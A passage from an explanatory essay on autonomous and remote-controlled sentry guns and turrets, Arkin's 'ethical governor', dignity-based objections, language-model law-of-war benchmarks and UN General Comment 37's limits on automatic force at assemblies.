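The three sentry guns recognise people mainly by heat and movement, so SIPRI concludes that they cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. The SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise arms raised in surrender, and the Super aEgis II can reportedly detect explosives under a person's outer clothing.

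Samsung's arms subsidiary denied that the SGR-A1 could fire by itself, but Lawfare notes that the roboticist Ronald Arkin, several news outlets and a report for the US Office of Naval Research all described an autonomous function. Human Rights Watch (2012) described a gun that fires if a human gives the command. The two sides may have been talking about different things, since a gun can have a function that its users never switch on.

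DODAAM designed the Super aEgis II to detect, challenge, warn and shoot without human help. Prospective buyers worried that the gun would make mistakes, so the company added a mode in which a person supervises and can override it, and another in which a person must unlock it and fire. DODAAM told journalists that every customer had chosen the strictest mode. The difference between a human-controlled gun and an autonomous weapon may therefore be only a setting, and outsiders have only the manufacturer's word for which setting its customers use.

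Accounts also differ on where South Korea tried these guns. According to SIPRI, the army never fielded them in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons there. But Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010) cites a South Korean news agency's report of a trial at a guard post on the zone's southern side. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* also mentions reported tests of the Super aEgis II in the zone. These accounts may be compatible, since the army could have tested the guns there without deploying them.

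There is little military need for a sentry gun to fire without approval. The Super aEgis II can supposedly detect a person 3 kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres away at night, distances that would take about 36 and 26 minutes to walk. Its operator would usually have time to look, call a superior and look again, whereas a ship's crew may have seconds to respond to a missile.

Approval would not take many people either. On perfectly flat ground, about 55 guns with a range of 2.2 kilometres could cover the 240 kilometres of the Korean border. The SGR-A1 reportedly needs an operator and a commander, so staffing 55 of them in three shifts would take 330 people. Hilly ground might require ten times as many, which would still be a small part of South Korea's army. Because the guns do not move, operators could control them by cable, as on a ship.

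Interest in automating this border continues. A brief for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2026) describes growing calls to monitor demilitarised zones with AI and uncrewed systems. Monitoring does not require a gun, and there seems to be no confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 of an army letting a sentry gun decide by itself to shoot people.

### The turrets in Al Arub and Hebron

The Smart Shooter turrets are not autonomous weapons, but they show what happens when soldiers can use force against a crowd from safety. Two of them stand on a guard tower above the Al Arub refugee camp, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022). Another stands over a checkpoint in Hebron. They fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. An army spokesman said that the Hebron trial did not include remote control of live gunfire,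 according to Vice's *Israel Deploys AI-Powered Turret in the West Bank*.

A soldier inside the tower selects a person, and the software can lock the turret onto a particular part of that person's body. The software fires only after calculating the effects of wind, distance and speed. The company's chief executive, Michal Mor, said a human always decides who is a legitimate target. She also said the system reduces casualties by keeping soldiers away from violence and making their shots more accurate.

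But residents of Al Arub said that the turrets fired without warning and had repeatedly drenched the camp in gas, and a student described clashes almost every night. The army's claim about accuracy doesn't address the complaint about gas, which spreads to people nobody targeted, and accuracy doesn't make up for a missing warning. The press account gives no figures for shots or injuries, so we can't tell from it whether the turrets led soldiers to use more force or less.

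### The sequence as software

A simple version of the sequence has five states. The gun moves to the next state when a condition is met and returns to watching if the person goes back behind the line.

| State | What the gun does | What moves it on |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Finds a person across the line | The person is still there a moment later |
| Challenge | Plays an order to go back, for 3 seconds | The recording ends |
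| Wait | Counts 10 seconds | The person is still across the line |
| Warn | Plays a final warning for 3 seconds and counts 10 more | The person is still across the line |
| Shoot, or request the shot | Fires, or asks an operator to approve | |

Suppose such a gun guards a food store, and its line is 50 metres from the gate. About 600 people are waiting behind the line in a narrow street when a rumour spreads that the food is running out. The people at the back press forward, pushing six people at the front across the line.

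The gun detects all six and orders them back in their own language. They understand the order and want to obey, but they can't move against the crowd. Ten seconds later they are still across the line, so the gun warns that it will fire. They shout to the people behind them, who cannot hear. The count ends 26 seconds after the challenge began, and the gun shoots them.

Six harmless people died even though the sensors and loudspeaker worked correctly and the software followed the rule. None of them threatened anyone, so the law-enforcement standard forbade the shots. If there was a war, they were civilians who had taken no part in it. The rule counted anyone who had not gone back as an attacker. A better camera would not have prevented the deaths, because it would only have confirmed that they had not gone back.

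The wait would have to be much longer to help. If the street behind them is five metres wide and people leave at the rate seen when the crowd at Mina began to stall, 600 people need 150 seconds to clear it, even if those at the back start to leave as soon as the gun gives its first order. That is almost six times as long as the whole sequence. Recognising surrender might not save the six either, because people in a crush often cannot raise their arms.

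The same gun would do badly against a determined attacker. A man running at 5 metres per second would cover the 50 metres to the gate in 10 seconds, before his time to respond to the challenge had run out. Designers could make the gun skip steps when someone moves fast, but then it would shoot people who run towards the gate to escape the crush.

A soldier with the same orders might also fire, but he might see that the six were leaning backwards, or refuse to shoot them. Automation would help most in preventing killings like those in Londonderry, where soldiers lost their self-control and broke a fairly strict rule. It would help least where the rule itself permits the killing, and every gate with the same gun would then have the same faulty rule.

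### Three changes to the rule

The table compares the original gun with three versions that each change one thing. The armed men walk slowly enough for the gun to finish its sequence.

| Version | The six | A deaf man alone | An armed man alone | An armed man in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Die | Dies | Gun shoots him | Gun shoots him and anyone with him |
| No lethal state | Survive | Survives | Guards must deal with him | Guards must deal with him |
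| Human approval | Depends on the operator | Depends on the operator | Operator can approve | Operator has to tell him from the others |
| Halt when several people are present | Survive | Dies | Gun shoots him | Gun does nothing |

If the system has no lethal state, its warning sequence ends with an alarm, and guards come to investigate. They may arrive late or be in danger themselves, but a barrier can give them time. This is the safest version for harmless people, provided that the designers do not replace the bullets with tear gas, which could turn a crowd's push into a fatal crush.

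The value of human approval depends on what the operator sees. A wide picture would show her 600 people pressing on six. A close-up of one person labelled "two warnings ignored" would look to her like defiance, and automation bias could lead her to approve the shot. The request for approval should therefore show the crowd, and the gun should hold fire if she does not answer.

If the weapon halted whenever several people were present, the six would be saved without anyone having to pay attention, but the deaf man would not be helped. An attacker could defeat this safeguard by bringing another person. It also depends on a correct count, and people pressed together may register as one large shape on a heat sensor.

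The first two changes work well together. The gun could watch and warn by itself, while guards behind cover decide whether to use force. None of the three changes corrects the original mistake of using a person's position as evidence of a threat. To correct that, the gun would have to recognise that someone is about to kill, which is far harder than detecting that he has crossed a line.

### Arkin's ethical governor

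Arkin, who works at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks machines could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. He and his colleagues designed an "ethical governor", a separate piece of software between the system that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. It is named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.

The governor checks a proposed attack against two lists. One contains prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement, such as a ban on attacking hospitals. The other contains obligations from the commander's orders, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. The weapon can fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. The target must first pass a set threshold of certainty. Changing the prohibitions that come from the law of war requires special permission.

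If an attack passes these checks, the software looks for the weapon and aiming point that would do the least harm to civilians while still destroying the target. It compares the expected harm with a table that has five levels of military importance and four levels of collateral damage. The table allows no collateral damage for targets of the lowest importance and any level of it for targets of the highest.

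Arkin's team tried the governor on a simulated drone. In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside an area where it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the strike because the software classified the cemetery as a protected cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor rejected aiming points that would damage either building and found one that spared both, although the people in the taxi might die.

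These tests show that the logic works when the facts are right. The simulation supplied those facts, including which people were enemy soldiers. The team assumed accurate identification and made up the weapons data and the table. The governor also had no information about funerals. If the same mourners had been walking along an open road with a coffin, the rule that saved them would not have applied.

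Proportionality is a legal judgement about a particular attack, but whoever wrote this table for the software made that judgement in advance for every attack that falls into the same box. The table may make decisions more consistent, and a reviewer can read it. But the convoy's importance and the taxi's passengers still have to be sorted into categories before the software can compare them.

The governor might save the six people at the food store. If its rules prohibit firing on anyone it has not identified as an enemy fighter, it will block the shot. But if the rules of engagement classify anyone who ignores two warnings as hostile, it will approve the shot that the simpler gun would have fired.

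Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon planned to use the design. In a 2017 paper for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, he wrote that ethical software for the battlefield was probably "a decade or two away".

### A machine with nothing to lose

Arkin's best-known argument, which does not depend on the governor, is that a machine does not have to protect itself. Soldiers often shoot early because waiting could kill them, but designers can make a machine hold fire when the target's identity is uncertain, even if that means losing the machine. A machine also has no fear or anger to cloud its judgement, and Arkin thinks designers can keep it from distorting new information to fit earlier assumptions, as the crew of the *Vincennes* may have done.

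The checkpoint calculation supports his point about waiting. Soldiers who feared a bomb left a driver travelling at 80 km/h about 10 metres less than he needed to stop. A machine standing alone in their place could hold its fire however close the driver came, and he would stop 40 metres short of it.

That advantage disappears if the soldiers stand right behind the machine, because a bomb that reaches it will reach them too. The farther the machine is from the people it protects, the more room the driver has to brake. Commanders also have to be willing to lose expensive equipment. A government that programmed the machine to defend itself would lose the benefit that Arkin describes.

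A remotely controlled gun has the same advantage, since its operator is not in danger either. The argument is therefore a reason for moving people out of range, but not for removing them from the decision to fire. It may not even justify using a gun, because a machine that can wait for a car to reach it could often be an unarmed barrier.

Operators who are out of danger can wait before firing, but firing is also less risky for them. The operators at Al Arub sat inside a tower, and residents still complained of frequent fire without warning. Designers would have to write rules that make the machine wait before firing, and test that it does.

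### Intent and dignity

Noel Sharkey, who ranked the levels of human control, doubts that machines can make the necessary judgements. A sensor may detect a human shape and perhaps a weapon, but the law does not define a civilian in terms that a program can check. Knowing whether someone means harm requires understanding people and what is going on around them, which he thinks these machines cannot do.

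The six at the food store illustrate his argument well, because a person who understood crowds would know why they had not gone back. But soldiers often misread intent too, as McChrystal's remark about shootings in Afghanistan suggests. A fair test would compare the weapon with those soldiers, not with an ideal observer who has plenty of time.

Machines can also detect some relevant facts more easily than people can. A camera above the food store could detect the kind of crowd turbulence that Helbing and colleagues measured at Mina, which a guard at ground level might take for a riot, and signal the gun to stop. The camera would not reveal what any one person intended, but it wouldn't need to, since a mistaken halt does much less harm than a mistaken shot. Sharkey's objection is therefore a strong one to using software to find reasons to kill, but a much weaker one to using it to find reasons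 to hold fire.

In 2012 the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill to an automatic process. In his view, taking a life is justified only if someone has considered the reasons for and against it, and a machine that matches data to a rule does not consider anything. Better sensors would not remove this objection. Other critics say that such a machine violates human dignity because it treats the person it kills as an object to process.

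One difficulty with the appeal to dignity is that soldiers already kill people in war without thinking about them individually, as when they fire artillery. A paratrooper who fires at a fleeing boy without caring whether he is a threat does not respect the boy's dignity either. Another difficulty is that relying on soldiers could lead to more wrongful deaths. If soldiers at such gates wrongly killed ten people a year and machines wrongly killed two, insisting on soldiers would mean eight more wrongful deaths a year, and it is hard to see how those eight people would gain any dignity from it.

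Asaro's case is stronger at the gate than on the battlefield. Under the law-enforcement standard, each shot needs a reason that concerns the person it hits, so somebody must have considered that person. There is also a third option besides frightened soldiers and independent machines. A machine that waits while its operator decides from a safe place could save most of the same lives, and she usually has time to decide. Until someone shows that an independent gun does better than that arrangement, accepting the dignity argument means giving up little.

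The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would rule out the fully automatic gun. According to SIPRI, some lawyers disagree with this position and think a fully automatic mode could be lawful in a place such as the Korean demilitarised zone, where civilians are unlikely to be present and the circumstances would make the force proportionate. They still have to account for soldiers who surrender and defectors who cross the zone on foot.

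### Testing language models on the rules

The guns described so far use fixed rules and simple sensors. Researchers have begun to test whether large language models, which can read rules written in ordinary words, apply military law correctly. Armed forces are more likely to use these models for planning and intelligence than to fire weapons, but the tests are still relevant to whether machines can follow rules on lethal force.

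*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 commercial and open models on 519 prompts based on American guidance on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. It measured how accurately the models answered and how often they refused. The models varied substantially in how well they followed the rules, so an army could get different legal advice if it changed its supplier.

A test of 519 prompts can identify a poor model but is too small to show that a model is safe enough for a weapon. If a model answered 90 per cent of the prompts correctly, the margin of error would be about 2.6 percentage points. Even a model that answered every prompt correctly could have a true error rate of almost 0.6 per cent, or about six mistakes in every 1,000 encounters. The rate could be higher still if the encounters did not resemble the prompts.

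Refusals are also hard to interpret because their effect depends on how the model is used. If a weapon's software treats a missing answer as an order to hold fire, a model that refuses too often is inconvenient but safe. But an officer who asks whether a planned strike is lawful and gets no answer may go ahead without advice.

Two other benchmarks put models in more demanding situations. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses simulated conflicts to compare how well models follow the legal rules on targeting and how much civilian harm they tolerate. *WARBENCH* (2026) stress-tests leading models on military decisions to find weaknesses in how they handle international law. These tests reveal more than a quiz, because a model may state a rule correctly and then choose an action that breaks it.

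Written tests all leave out the hardest part of the food-store case, which is detecting from the gun's camera that people were pushed over the line. A prompt that describes "six people pushed over a line by the crowd behind them" already supplies that fact, and almost any capable model should then advise against shooting. A realistic test would use video of crowds without an explanation and count how often the model asked for help or held fire when it could not tell what was happening.

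### General Comment 37 and automatic force

In General Comment 37, the UN Human Rights Committee holds states fully responsible for any remotely controlled weapons they use at an assembly. It warns that these weapons may raise tensions and allows them "only with great caution". It says fully autonomous weapons that can use lethal force on participants "without meaningful human intervention" must never be used for law enforcement at assemblies.

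During the first reading, Committee members agreed that such weapons were not yet available but that the text should prohibit them anyway, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes the First Reading of Its Draft General Comment* (2019). Christof Heyns, the lawyer leading the drafting, was concerned about who would answer for a robot's mistakes. He added the word "meaningful", which makes it harder for a government to satisfy the rule by having someone merely press a button.

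The draft ban covered "lethal or less-lethal force", according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record (partial) of the 3684th meeting* (2019), but the final version mentions only lethal force. The draft would have banned a turret that chose its own targets and fired tear gas at them. The final version may not, though the turret would still have to meet the Comment's conditions for using gas. Sponge-tipped bullets are harder to classify, since they can kill even though armies call them non-lethal.

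The turrets at Al Arub and Hebron are remotely controlled, so the relevant part of the Comment is the duty of caution. Residents described the turrets firing without warning, which would be very hard to reconcile with that duty. Israel has long maintained that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the treaty that the Comment interprets, does not apply in the West Bank. The International Court of Justice rejected that view in a 2004 advisory opinion.

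Lawyers also disagree about how much weight a general comment carries. Governments agreed to the Covenant, which does not mention autonomous weapons, but they did not vote on the Committee's interpretation of it. A government could therefore argue that the Committee's 18 experts cannot create a weapons ban. But the Covenant itself set up the Committee and authorised it to make general comments, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice said that the Committee's interpretations deserve "great weight", though it did not call them binding.

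A government that rejected the Comment would still be bound by the Covenant's ban on arbitrary killing. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons could not comply with that ban in law enforcement and would also be incompatible with the right to assemble. The ban on arbitrary killing matters most for people like the six at the food store, because a queue for food might not count as an assembly. The Committee was mainly concerned with gatherings held to express something.
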